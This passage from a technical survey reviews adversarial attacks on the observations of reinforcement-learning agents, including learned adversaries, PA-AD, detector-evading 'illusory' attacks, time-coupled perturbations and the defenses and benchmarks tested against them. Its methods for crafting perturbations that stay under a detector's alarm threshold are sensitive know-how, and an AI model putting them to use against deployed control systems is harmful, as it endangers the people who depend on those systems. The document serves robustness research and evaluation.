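Adversarial perturbations first became known as a defect of neural networks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a small grid world to test whether an agent without a network is also vulnerable. The agent starts in one cell and earns 1 for reaching a target, which ends the episode. It loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. Its policy is a table with an entry for each cell, computed exactly, so there is no approximation error to exploit.

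With accurate observations, the agent walks to the target. The adversary can report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. Under the worst adversary, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target. The paper gives the agent's return as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted sum of an endless series of losses. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the calculation, the discounted sum cannot fall below −10.

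The policy fails because neighbouring cells can require different actions. A step to the right may be correct in one cell but lead into a trap from the next. Making a network respond more smoothly to its inputs would not fix this, because a good policy has to change its action between those two cells.

Memory can help, because an agent that remembers its recent moves has some idea of where it is. Zhang and colleagues held the adversary fixed and used a planning program, SARSOP, to compute a policy with eight memory states, which earned almost the full reward. Because the adversary could not adapt to the new policy, the result shows only that memory can defeat one known adversary.

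An agent without memory may have no best policy. In a three-state example from the 2020 paper, the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns no reward under the worst adversary. A policy that picks actions at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations, so the adversary can't influence it.

### Learning the adversary

A grid has few enough cells for a computer to check every allowed observation. A robot's readings are continuous, so the sum and the minimum in the Bellman equation are out of reach. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the exact calculation in 2021 with a neural network trained by trial and error:

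1. The adversary's network receives the true state s and outputs a probability distribution over shifts. The method samples one shift, Δ, with one entry per reading.
2. It projects s + Δ into B(s) by clipping each reading, as PGD does.
3. The agent receives the clipped observation ŝ and acts on it.
4. The simulator moves on from the true state and returns the agent's reward r and the next state s′.
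5. The method stores s, Δ, −r and s′ as one step of the adversary's experience.
6. After a batch of steps, a standard algorithm updates the adversary's network to make larger future rewards more likely. The cycle then repeats.

For the last step, Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy. They had trained the robots with the same algorithm.

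This attack needs the true state, the agent's reward and a great many practice episodes, but not access to the agent's parameters or gradients. A developer with a simulator already has everything the attack needs, while an outsider would probably have to build a copy of the robot first.

The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it refers to this attack. The decision process has an optimal adversary, but a neural network is not guaranteed to find it.

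### Two attacks that use gradients instead

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned adversary with two attacks from their 2020 paper. Both attacks use the agent's gradients to search for an observation at each step, much as PGD does.

The maximal action difference attack appeared as MAD in the Atari comparison with SEBA. A PPO policy outputs an average action μ(s), such as a set of joint torques, and adds random variation with covariance Σ. The attack picks the ŝ in B(s) that maximizes

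(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

This is the squared distance between the two average actions, measured relative to the random variation. Since the distance is zero at ŝ = s, the gradient there is zero too, so the search adds random noise to its steps to leave that point.

A theorem in the 2020 paper motivates the attack. It says that the loss in value under the worst adversary is at most α times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

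α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × (the largest absolute reward)

This bound is very loose. For γ = 0.99, the value used to train the robots, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore useful only when the probabilities change by less than about 0.01. It shows that an agent whose actions hardly change loses little reward, but it doesn't show that the biggest change in actions does the most damage.

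The robust Sarsa attack instead looks for actions with bad consequences. An earlier attack did this with the agent's own value estimates, but PPO learns only the value V(s) of each state, not Q-values for actions. An attack that lowers V(ŝ) produces an observation that resembles a bad situation, but the agent's response may still be a good action in the true state. One defended Hopper agent scored slightly higher under that attack (3,789) than with no attack (3,705).

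Robust Sarsa learns its own Q by watching the agent act. (Sarsa is an older algorithm, whose name stands for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) It minimizes

Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γ Q(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]² + λ Σᵢ max over â near aᵢ of [ Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

The first sum makes Q consistent with the rewards the agent receives. The second penalizes Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the attack might exploit weaknesses in Q, which is also a neural network, and find an action that Q wrongly rates as terrible. Once Q is trained, the attack uses gradients to find an observation ŝ that lowers Q(s, μ(ŝ)), keeping s at the true state.

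An undefended Hopper agent had an average return of 2,757 under the attack without the penalty and 779 under the attack with it. The penalty does not always strengthen the attack. On a Humanoid robot, the agent's return was 1,036 with the penalty and 716 without it.

Another limitation of Robust Sarsa is that it learns Q from episodes without an attack, so Q only estimates what follows one bad action if the adversary then stops. The learned adversary trains on episodes in which the attack continues, so it can set up a fall many steps in advance.

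### Results on undefended robots

The experiments used four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator that earn reward mainly by moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. Each figure is an average return over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Readings | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
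| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

The learned adversary did the most damage on all four robots. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it also caused a different kind of failure. Robust Sarsa nearly stopped these robots, leaving a small positive return, whereas the learned adversary made them run backwards, so the agent's skill at running lowered its return.

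Random noise, the control, does about 40% as much damage as the learned adversary on Hopper, but only about 6% as much on Ant. The control is an imperfect match because it draws each change uniformly between −ε and ε, so the average change is half the permitted size, and changes at successive steps tend to cancel. A learned adversary can push a reading to its limit and hold it there. A random shift of full size, held constant for a whole episode, would be a stricter control.

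The control result also depends on details of the test. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 2,915 under random noise at the same ε for a Hopper agent with the same unattacked return of 3,167. The gap between 2,915 and 2,101 is too large to be chance over 50 episodes each, so the noise or the set-up probably differed.

The attacks also differed in search effort. The table gives the lowest return among 30 separately trained Q functions for robust Sarsa, and among 100 to 200 adversaries trained with different settings for the learned adversary. Taking the lowest return from many attempts is the right way to find an agent's weakest point, but it is less suitable for ranking attack methods, since some of the learned adversary's lead over maximal action difference may come from the extra attempts.

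### What ε measures

Hopper's ε of 0.075 applies to normalized readings rather than to radians or metres. For agents trained with an algorithm called DDPG, the 2020 paper divides each reading by its standard deviation, measured while an undefended agent runs without an attack. If the PPO agents use the same scaling, 0.075 means 7.5% of each reading's standard deviation. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, that is 0.015 radians, or a little under one degree.

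Scaling by standard deviation means that switching between metres and centimetres, as in the worked example at the start, no longer alters the budget. It also makes the budget depend on how the robot moves, so readings from a joint that swings widely can be perturbed more than readings from one that barely moves, even if identical sensors measure both. If each agent's readings are scaled separately, two agents tested at the same ε may face physically different perturbations.

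This definition does not relate ε to the accuracy of real sensors. The DDPG experiments on a simulated arm called Reacher used an ε of 1.5 standard deviations, far more than a small measurement error. To set a realistic budget, a robot's developer would have to choose a limit for each sensor from its data sheet.

### A defense that made the robot easier to attack

The learned adversary also changed how some defenses appeared to perform. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed training agents under an attack based on the agent's value estimates. Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent in this way and compared it with the undefended one:

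| Hopper agent | No attack | Lowest return under the five earlier attacks | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Trained under a value-based attack | 2,755 | 1,219 | 291 |

A tester who used only the five earlier attacks, which include random noise and robust Sarsa, would have concluded that the defense raised the worst return by half. But under the learned adversary, the defended agent scored less than half as much as the undefended one. It had become better at handling the kind of perturbation it was trained on, but it failed badly under a different kind.

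Under the strongest attack on each robot, the defense lowered the return on Walker2d from 1,086 to 733, but raised it on HalfCheetah from −660 to 447 and on Ant from −872 to −672.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's robustness by its worst result against well over a hundred adversaries. Because training results vary a lot from run to run, they trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. They picked that agent using only the earlier attacks, which saved computation, but it may not have been the median under the learned attack.

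Taking the lowest of many averages introduces a small bias, since an adversary can produce the lowest average partly through luck in its 50 episodes. The bias is negligible when returns hardly vary, as with the undefended Hopper agent, whose return under the learned adversary had a standard deviation of 9. It could matter for a defended Hopper agent whose return averaged 1,076 with a standard deviation of 791. Running the selected adversary again on new episodes would remove the bias.

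### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

Weak attacks may produce weak defenses, so a natural next step is to train the agent against a learned adversary. Zhang and colleagues' method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the two networks in turns. The adversary learns from a batch of episodes while the agent stays fixed, and then the agent learns while the adversary stays fixed. The agent has to learn from the perturbed observation ŝ that it received, because using the true state in its updates led to worse performance.

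While the adversary is fixed, the agent has only partial information about the true state and has to infer the rest. Past observations and actions help it do this, as in the grid world. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. When they attacked these agents, they gave the adversary an LSTM as well.

They combined this with a smoothness penalty from their 2020 work. During training, the penalty estimates how far any observation in B(s) could move the agent's action and adds the size of that change to the loss. The lowest returns under any of the six attacks show how the pieces contribute:

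| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | −660 | −872 |
| Memory only | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Alternating training | 2,170 | 33 |
| Alternating training with memory | 2,485 | 716 |
| Alternating training with memory and smoothness penalty | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory alone does little, presumably because an agent trained without an adversary never learns that its readings can be wrong. On Ant, alternating training without the penalty helps much less than the penalty does. The adversary may be too hard to train when it has 111 readings to perturb, leaving the agent to train against a weak opponent. The combination beats every other row on both robots, which suggests that the penalty and the adversary address different weaknesses. The penalty limits how sharply the network responds to small changes, and the adversary exposes bad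 decisions that remain even when its response is smooth.

Each defense has a drawback. The penalty alone cut HalfCheetah's unattacked return from 7,117 to 3,632, while the full combination cut it only to 6,157. Alternating training took 5 million simulation steps on the three smaller robots instead of 2 million. The extra training does not seem to explain the gain in robustness, because Zhang and colleagues found that training the undefended agents for longer made no difference under strong attacks.

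The learned adversary did not find the worst perturbation for the best-defended HalfCheetah agent. It left the agent with a return of 5,058, while robust Sarsa left it with 4,806. A true worst-case adversary would have lowered the return at least as much as robust Sarsa did.

### PA-AD: choosing the action before the observation

An adversary for Ant has to learn a shift with 111 entries, and one for an Atari game has to learn a shift for every pixel. Yet a perturbed observation affects the environment only through the agent's action, and an Ant robot's action has just eight numbers, one for each joint motor. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, used this to divide the search between two components, which they call the director and the actor. Their method, PA-AD, works as follows for robots:

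1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and outputs a target action â.
2. The actor, an optimization procedure that does not learn, uses the agent's gradients to find the ŝ in B(s) for which the agent's action comes closest to â.
3. The agent acts on ŝ, and the environment moves on from the true state.
4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns which targets pay off over the episode.

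The director does not know in advance which actions the actor can produce within ε. If the actor cannot produce the target action, the agent takes a different one, and the director learns from the result.

When an agent chooses at random among a few actions, the director outputs a direction with one number per action, positive if that action should become more likely and negative if less. The numbers add up to zero because probability gained by one action must come from others. The actor then pushes the agent's probabilities as far in that direction as ε allows. Sun and colleagues prove that the search can be limited to these maximal pushes, because at least one worst adversary always lies on the outer edge of what the budget permits.

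PA-AD resembles the baseline attack of Tretschk and colleagues on Pong, but adds a proof that the best director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, forms a worst-case adversary. In practice, the director may not be the best possible, and the actor may not solve its problem exactly.

Sun and colleagues tested undefended PPO agents with the same unattacked returns and the same ε as in the 2021 experiments:

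| Robot | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | −872 | −2,580 |

In theory, both methods have the same optimum, so the differences reflect how close each search came to it. PA-AD gains the most on Ant, where it reduces the search from 111 numbers to eight. Its weaker result on HalfCheetah shows that a smaller search does not guarantee a stronger attack. A tester who can run both should report the lower of the two returns.

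The gap was much wider on Atari games. In Pong, with ε = 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, a DQN agent kept a score of 20 out of 21 against the learned adversary. After the same number of training steps, PA-AD reduced the agent's score to −21, the lowest possible. In RoadRunner, with ε = 0.0005, the agent scored 46,278 without an attack, 43,615 against the learned adversary and 0 against PA-AD. Both limits, like the smallest one used by Huang and colleagues, are well below one brightness level.

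PA-AD is more efficient, but its actor needs the agent's gradients. The learned adversary remains the natural choice when the tester can only run the agent and the agent's observations have few dimensions.

### How long the defended agents stayed robust

PA-AD also broke agents that had withstood all the earlier attacks. The table gives the lowest return before PA-AD, the return under PA-AD, and the lowest return of a new agent that Sun and colleagues trained in alternation with PA-AD itself:

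| Robot | Smoothness penalty: before PA-AD | Under PA-AD | Alternating training with memory and penalty: before PA-AD | Under PA-AD | Trained against PA-AD: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 2,986 |

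With the same budget, a better search for perturbations cut the best-defended Ant agent's supposed worst-case return by 94%. The agents in the last column look better, but they trained against the strongest attack in the comparison. The comparison includes no later attack, so their figures warrant the same caution as the 3,765 did before PA-AD.

The choice of summary statistic can also change which agent looks more robust. Sun and colleagues highlight the agent with the highest average return across attacks. On Walker2d, the agent with only the smoothness penalty has a higher average than the one from alternating training (3,259 versus 3,178), but its lowest return is worse (1,042 versus 1,224). Including a weak attack raises the average, even though a real adversary has no reason to use one.

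### A shared benchmark in 2026

These comparisons were possible because the researchers reused each other's robots, limits and sometimes agents. Elsewhere, each team tends to write its own attack code and choose its own ε. The software library *RoAd-RL* aims to standardize the process. A tester picks policies, attacks, defenses and performance measures, and the library runs every combination with fixed random seeds. Besides the average return, it can report the returns in the worst episodes and the area under the curve of return against ε, which avoids relying on a single value of ε.

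Its first benchmark covers 192 combinations of attack and defense on two tasks, landing a spacecraft using 8 readings and driving on a motorway using 25. The agents use DQN, PPO and a third algorithm, SAC. Some common defenses harmed the agent more than the attacks they were meant to stop. Temporal smoothing, which replaces each observation with the average of the last three, consistently performed well.

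The benchmark's three attacks are FGSM, ten-step PGD and a method that alters only the most influential readings. None is a learned adversary, and all compute the perturbation for each time step separately. The library gives each attack the agent's policy but not the defense, so the attack computes its perturbation as if there were no defense. These attacks are therefore not adaptive by the standard that Athalye and colleagues set for image classifiers.

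This could matter a great deal for temporal smoothing. Averaging three observations weakens perturbations whose direction changes from step to step, but it doesn't weaken a constant shift. A learned adversary could learn this on its own if the tester trained it with smoothing switched on, because the defense would be part of its environment. The adversary would need the last two perturbed observations as extra inputs, since the average depends on them.

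*RoAd-RL* also applies an l-infinity limit to agents that choose from a list of actions but an l2 limit to agents with continuous actions. An l-infinity limit of ε allows an l2 distance of up to 2.8ε with 8 readings and 5ε with 25. At the same ε, an agent with continuous actions therefore faces a much smaller perturbation and may look more robust for that reason alone.

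## Limits set over a whole episode: undetectable, time-coupled and reward-preserving perturbations

The learned adversaries described above plan for a whole episode, but their perturbations are still limited one step at a time. Such a limit can allow a sequence of observations that the environment could never produce. Suppose a cart rolls along a track at 1 metre per second and reports its position and speed 50 times a second, so its position should advance by 2 centimetres between reports. The adversary may shift each reported position by up to 5 centimetres. If it alternately adds and subtracts 5 centimetres, the cart appears to jump 8 centimetres backwards and then 12 forwards, while the reported speed stays at 1 metre per second. Each shift is within the limit, but anyone who compares two successive reports can see that they are inconsistent.

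A per-step limit also rules out perturbations that would be much harder to notice. For example, an adversary could report a false but consistent series of readings in which the cart gradually slows down and stops. No single reading would look odd, but the reported position would soon be metres from the true one, far outside the limit.

Researchers have therefore tried other limits: on how detectable the whole sequence is, how quickly the perturbation changes, and how much of the task's reward it makes impossible to earn.

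### Detectability as a budget

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, compare two probability distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Call the distribution without an attack ρ, and the distribution under an adversary ν ρ_ν. An illusory attack solves

minimize E[return] over ν, subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ κ

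KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log ρ − log ρ_ν over normal trajectories, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The budget κ caps this divergence. (Franzmeyer and colleagues call the budget ε, which here already stands for the per-step limit.) If κ is zero, the attack is "perfect", and the agent's observations have exactly the same statistics as in normal operation.

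Even a perfect attack can do harm, as a one-step example shows. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that matches the state. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, so the attack can be detected over many episodes. The perfect attack always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent still observes A one-third of the time, but the observation is wrong in two-thirds of episodes. The expected return is 1/6 rather than 1/3 because the two states give different rewards.

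This attack works only because the starting state is random. If the environment always started in A, an agent that knew this would recognize any report of B as false.

### How evidence accumulates

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss an attack. By a standard inequality, the rates of these two errors add up to at least ½ exp(−D), where D is the divergence. Random guessing gives a sum of 1.

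Suppose each step of an attack adds 0.01 nats of divergence. After one step, the lower bound on the combined error rate is ½ exp(−0.01), or about 0.495. After 500 steps, the divergence is 5 nats and the bound is about 0.003. An attack that is almost undetectable from one step can therefore become easy to detect over an episode.

The bound is a lower limit on any detector's error rate, and the actual rate may be higher. For example, in a sensor with independent Gaussian noise, a constant shift of 0.14 standard deviations adds 0.01 nats of divergence per step. A detector designed for that exact shift has a combined error rate of 0.94 after one step and 0.11 after 500. To keep the total divergence over all 500 steps at 0.01 nats, the adversary would have to reduce the shift to about 0.006 standard deviations.

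However, this definition does not guarantee that every attacked episode looks plausible. The divergence is an average over normal trajectories, so an adversary that does nothing in 99% of episodes and shows impossible observations in the other 1% uses only about 0.01 nats of the budget. The budget limits how reliably a detector can tell an attacked system from a normal one.

### Training an illusory attack

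To enforce the budget, Franzmeyer and colleagues use dual ascent, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The method alternates between two updates:

1. With λ fixed, it trains the adversary to lower the agent's return plus λ(D − κ).
2. It replaces λ with λ + a(D − κ), where a is a step size, or with zero if the result is negative.

The penalty grows when the attack is over budget and shrinks when it is under budget. In the one-step example, where the divergence can be computed exactly, this adjustment kept the attack tightly within its budget.

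For a simulated robot, computing the divergence between distributions over whole trajectories is impractical, so a prediction error replaces it. At each step, the simulator predicts the next observation from the agent's last observation and action. The penalty is the squared distance between this prediction and the observation the adversary shows the agent, averaged over the last 50 steps. The adversary receives the true state and the agent's history, and trains for four million steps.

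This substitute is weaker than the definition because it limits the average inconsistency per step, so the total evidence of the attack can still grow with the length of the episode. *CIVA*, which uses an illusory attack as a baseline for agents that see images, simplifies it further by penalizing each frame's distance from a predicted clean frame. Poor results from this simplified version may be weak evidence about the original attack.

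The perfect attack needs no training. In all four test environments, the starting states are symmetric about a central point, so the adversary can show the agent the mirror image of the true starting state. It then runs its own copy of the simulator from that mirrored state, feeding in the agent's actions and showing the agent the output. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

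### Results against a detector and against people

Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the agent a detector trained on normal trajectories. It scores how unusual each step looks and raises an alarm when high scores build up. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged about 3% of normal episodes. The table shows the agent's average return, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The learned adversary is the attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. Both this attack and the trained illusory attack had a per-step l2 limit of 0.2, applied to readings divided by their largest absolute value.

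| Environment | No attack | Learned adversary | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Hiding the attack made it barely less damaging on CartPole but considerably less damaging on the two robots. The perfect attack left Hopper with 71% of its normal return. The perfect attack had no per-step limit, which allowed it to do more damage than the trained one on Pendulum.

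The comparison favours the illusory attacks because the team tuned the trained attack's budget to this detector's sensitivity in each environment, while the learned adversary was not trained to avoid detection. A fairer test would reduce the learned adversary's limit until it set off as few alarms as the trained illusory attack, then compare the damage. Even with the limit cut to 0.05, the detector still flagged 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the environment.

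The HalfCheetah result also suggests that the trained attack was not truly undetectable. The detector flagged about 31 of the 1,000 normal episodes (3.1%) but none of the 1,000 attacked ones, a gap too large to be chance. The attacked sequences apparently looked more regular than normal ones, so a detector that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught them. The perfect attack triggered alarms at about the normal rate.

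Ten graduate students then watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory clip. They marked 34% of the normal videos as different, 81% of those under the learned adversary and 32% of those under the illusory attack. The difference between the normal and illusory-attack videos was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference, and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, which gave the viewers little evidence.

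### When detectability is the right limit

This budget is most justified when the attacker is deliberate and the system can respond to an alarm. Norm-based defenses do little against large perturbations. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations. It improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a small limit but only 15% at a limit of 0.2. Training against a learned adversary improved performance by 10% and 8%, respectively. An operator who faces large perturbations may therefore depend on detecting them, which gives an attacker who expects this a good reason to make them hard to detect.

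The response to an alarm also has to come in time. The experiments gave the adversary no credit for any episode the detector flagged, as if every alarm prevented the damage. But the CartPole agent earns one point per step, so a return of 9 means the pole fell after about nine steps. The per-episode detection rate does not show whether the alarm came before the fall.

An attack is undetectable only to a monitor that sees nothing except the falsified data. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent has no independent measure of its reward while it runs. A person watching the real pole would notice the perfect attack immediately, and a single sensor that the adversary could not alter would also reveal it. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a monitor that tracks the task reward. The adversary tries to cause safety violations, and its attack counts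 as stealthy if it lowers the task reward by no more than a set tolerance. The perfect attack on CartPole would be easy to detect by this standard, because it cuts the return from 500 to 30.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for stealth. Each observation should be reachable from the ones the agent has already seen, and the total distance between observed and true states over the last k steps should stay below a threshold. The second requirement matters when the agent has some independent knowledge of the true state. A sequence of false observations that follows the laws of physics meets the first requirement but can exceed the second's threshold by a wide margin.

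To stay undetected, an attacker also needs an accurate model of the environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their adversary the simulator, but an outsider would have to learn the dynamics by watching. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that situation. The attacker eavesdrops, estimates the dynamics and uses the estimate to generate false data for the agent, while the agent looks for a detection test whose guarantees hold as the trajectory grows without limit. A small error in the attacker's model can add evidence of the attack at every step, like the 0.01 nats in the example above.

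Accidental faults are not designed to avoid detection, so a tester who considers only undetectable perturbations can miss faults that matter. For example, if a position sensor freezes while the cart moves, its readings quickly become inconsistent with the cart's speed. The tester would leave this fault out because it is detectable, but an agent with no detector would still act on the frozen reading and might crash.

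### Limiting how fast a perturbation changes

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, keep the per-step limit and add a second one. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the adversary must satisfy

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. For Hopper, where ε is 0.075, ε̄ is 0.015. The adversary then needs five steps to build a reading's perturbation from zero to full size, and ten to move it from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect. If ε̄ is zero, the perturbation never changes, like a constant sensor bias.

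Their motivating example is wind, which seldom blows hard in one direction and then reverses a moment later. But wind changes the robot's true state, so a closer parallel for perturbed observations is a gyroscope that drifts as it warms up or a GPS error that changes gradually over several minutes. The limit does not describe events that change a reading abruptly, such as a loose cable, a lost data packet or a flash of glare.

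A suitable value for ε̄ depends on how often the agent acts. If an engineer doubles the control rate and keeps the same ε̄, the perturbation can change twice as much per second. To represent a real sensor, a tester should therefore convert the sensor's drift per second to a limit per step.

Slow changes can still be detectable. If the cart's reported position drifts by 1 millimetre per step, the positions imply a speed 5 centimetres per second higher than the speed reading. A detector might miss this mismatch at first, but evidence of it builds up with each step.

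Liang and colleagues found that adding the coupling limit can make an attack stronger in practice. They attacked WocaR-PPO, a previously published robust agent, at several values of ε̄. The attack did well at 0.02, and the agent's return rose as they loosened the limit. With perfect search, the extra limit could not strengthen the attack, because every perturbation that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first one alone. With the looser limit, the search must have missed stronger attacks that were available. A constant push to one side can do more damage than alternating pushes, and the coupling limit steers the search toward constant pushes.

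Testers whose threat model has only a per-step limit can still use a time-coupled attack as an additional search, because it also stays within that limit.

### Training against time-coupled attacks

The defense from the same paper, GRAD, trains agents and adversaries as opponents in a game. Unlike alternating training, it keeps earlier versions of both:

1. It maintains a set of agents and a set of adversaries, and records the average return for each pairing.
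2. From these returns, it computes a mixture of agents and a mixture of adversaries such that neither side could gain by changing its own mixture. This is a Nash equilibrium.
3. It trains a new agent against the mixture of adversaries, and a new adversary against the mixture of agents.
4. It adds both to their sets and repeats.

Liang and colleagues prove that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a finite length and the agent has a fixed number of discrete actions. Their robots have continuous actions, so the proof does not cover the experiments.

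They tested GRAD on five simulated robots, training a new PA-AD adversary against each finished agent. Under time-coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's return was on average 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. One of the alternatives had also trained against time-coupled attacks, using the usual alternating method, so exposure to such attacks doesn't fully explain GRAD's lead. In a variant that applied the coupling limit to the average of the last ten perturbations, GRAD's lead over the better of two alternatives ranged from 5% on HalfCheetah (4,439 to 4,228) to 36% on Humanoid (2,736 to 2,017).

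GRAD also trained for longer, with 10 million steps on the simpler robots and 20 million on the harder ones, compared with 2 million and 10 million for the agents from alternating training. Some of its lead may come from the extra training.

### Keeping part of the reward attainable

The third approach limits the consequences of an attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary could remove nearly all the information from an agent's observations and the agent could still recover. On the bridge, the same attack would make crossing almost impossible. An attack of fixed strength is therefore likely to be too weak in one place or too strong in the other.

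They call an attack ξ α-reward-preserving if, for every state s and action a,

Q*_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q*_worst(s, a) + α [ Q*(s, a) − Q*_worst(s, a) ]

Here Q* is the best achievable return without an attack, Q*_worst is the best under the worst attack within the overall limit, and Q*_ξ is the best under ξ. If Q* is 100, Q*_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the adversary must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable.

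"Attainable" refers to the best policy for an agent that has adapted to the attack. An attack can therefore satisfy the definition and still reduce the tested agent's return to almost nothing, as long as an adapted agent could have earned 68.

The value of α also determines how cautious the best policy is. Roughly, a safer option replaces a riskier one when its advantage under the worst attack exceeds α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage in normal conditions. For α = 0.6, this factor is 1.5. Schott and colleagues show the effect in a grid world where the adversary alters the results of the agent's moves. An agent that plans for the worst attack becomes so cautious that it avoids the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it reaches the goal.

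### Choosing the strength at each step

In a grid world, a computer can calculate all these values. For a robot, Schott and colleagues approximate them by choosing the direction and size of each perturbation separately. When the adversary alters observations, each step works as follows:

1. The adversary follows the gradient of an estimated Q-value back through the agent's policy. This gives the direction in which a small change to the readings makes the agent's action look worst.
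2. A trained network predicts the return for 40 possible perturbation sizes. The first is the maximum, and each of the others is three-quarters of the one before.
3. The adversary finds the largest size, η*, for which the predicted return is at least (1 − α) times the prediction under constant full-strength attack plus α times the prediction without an attack.
4. It draws the actual size at random from an exponential distribution that puts 99% of draws below η*.
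5. The agent acts on the perturbed observation, and the method uses the result to improve both the agent and the predictions.

The random draw exposes the network to many sizes, but the average draw is only about 22% of η*, so the attack is much milder than one fixed at η*.

The second, larger change in the approximation is that it uses a slowly updated copy of the agent being trained in place of the best policy for an agent that has adapted to the attack, which is unknown. The threshold therefore depends on what this agent would earn instead of what the best possible agent could earn.

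The experiments used one robot, HalfCheetah, with 20 million steps of ordinary training followed by 30 million under attack. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across a range of perturbation sizes, and α = 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at a constant size performed well mainly at that size. Drawing the size uniformly at random made agents robust to a broader range of sizes, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 still earned more reward, both with and without an attack. When the perturbation's direction was chosen in other ways, the α = 0.6 agent occasionally earned slightly less than an agent specialized for the test size.

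All these tests used random directions or single gradient steps, not a learned adversary. The results therefore support using the method to adjust difficulty during training, but they do not establish the agent's worst-case return.

### What reward preservation offers a tester

Schott and colleagues limit the adversary because an agent that always fails learns little. This reason doesn't apply to a tester looking for the worst failure, and a high return under a reward-preserving attack would overstate the agent's robustness.

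The method can still help locate weaknesses. With the agent held fixed, Schott and colleagues found that a smaller α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, while the return approached normal as α approached 1. A tester could record η* throughout an episode at a chosen α. Where η* is small, the trained network predicts that even a slight perturbation would greatly reduce the agent's return. An attacker choosing when to strike needs to know how much return the agent would lose. η* reflects this more directly than the gap between action probabilities used on Atari, but it is only as reliable as the network's predictions.

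With the original definition, a tester could also distinguish an agent's mistakes from a task that the attack made impossible. The approximate method doesn't allow this, because it uses the agent's own performance to estimate attainable reward. A tester can get some evidence by freezing the adversary and training a new agent against it, much as Zhang and colleagues did with a planning program in their grid world. If the new agent recovers most of the return, the task was still feasible and the original agent's policy was at fault. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the new agent may have failed to learn.

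## Changing what an image shows: natural distortions and diffusion-generated frames

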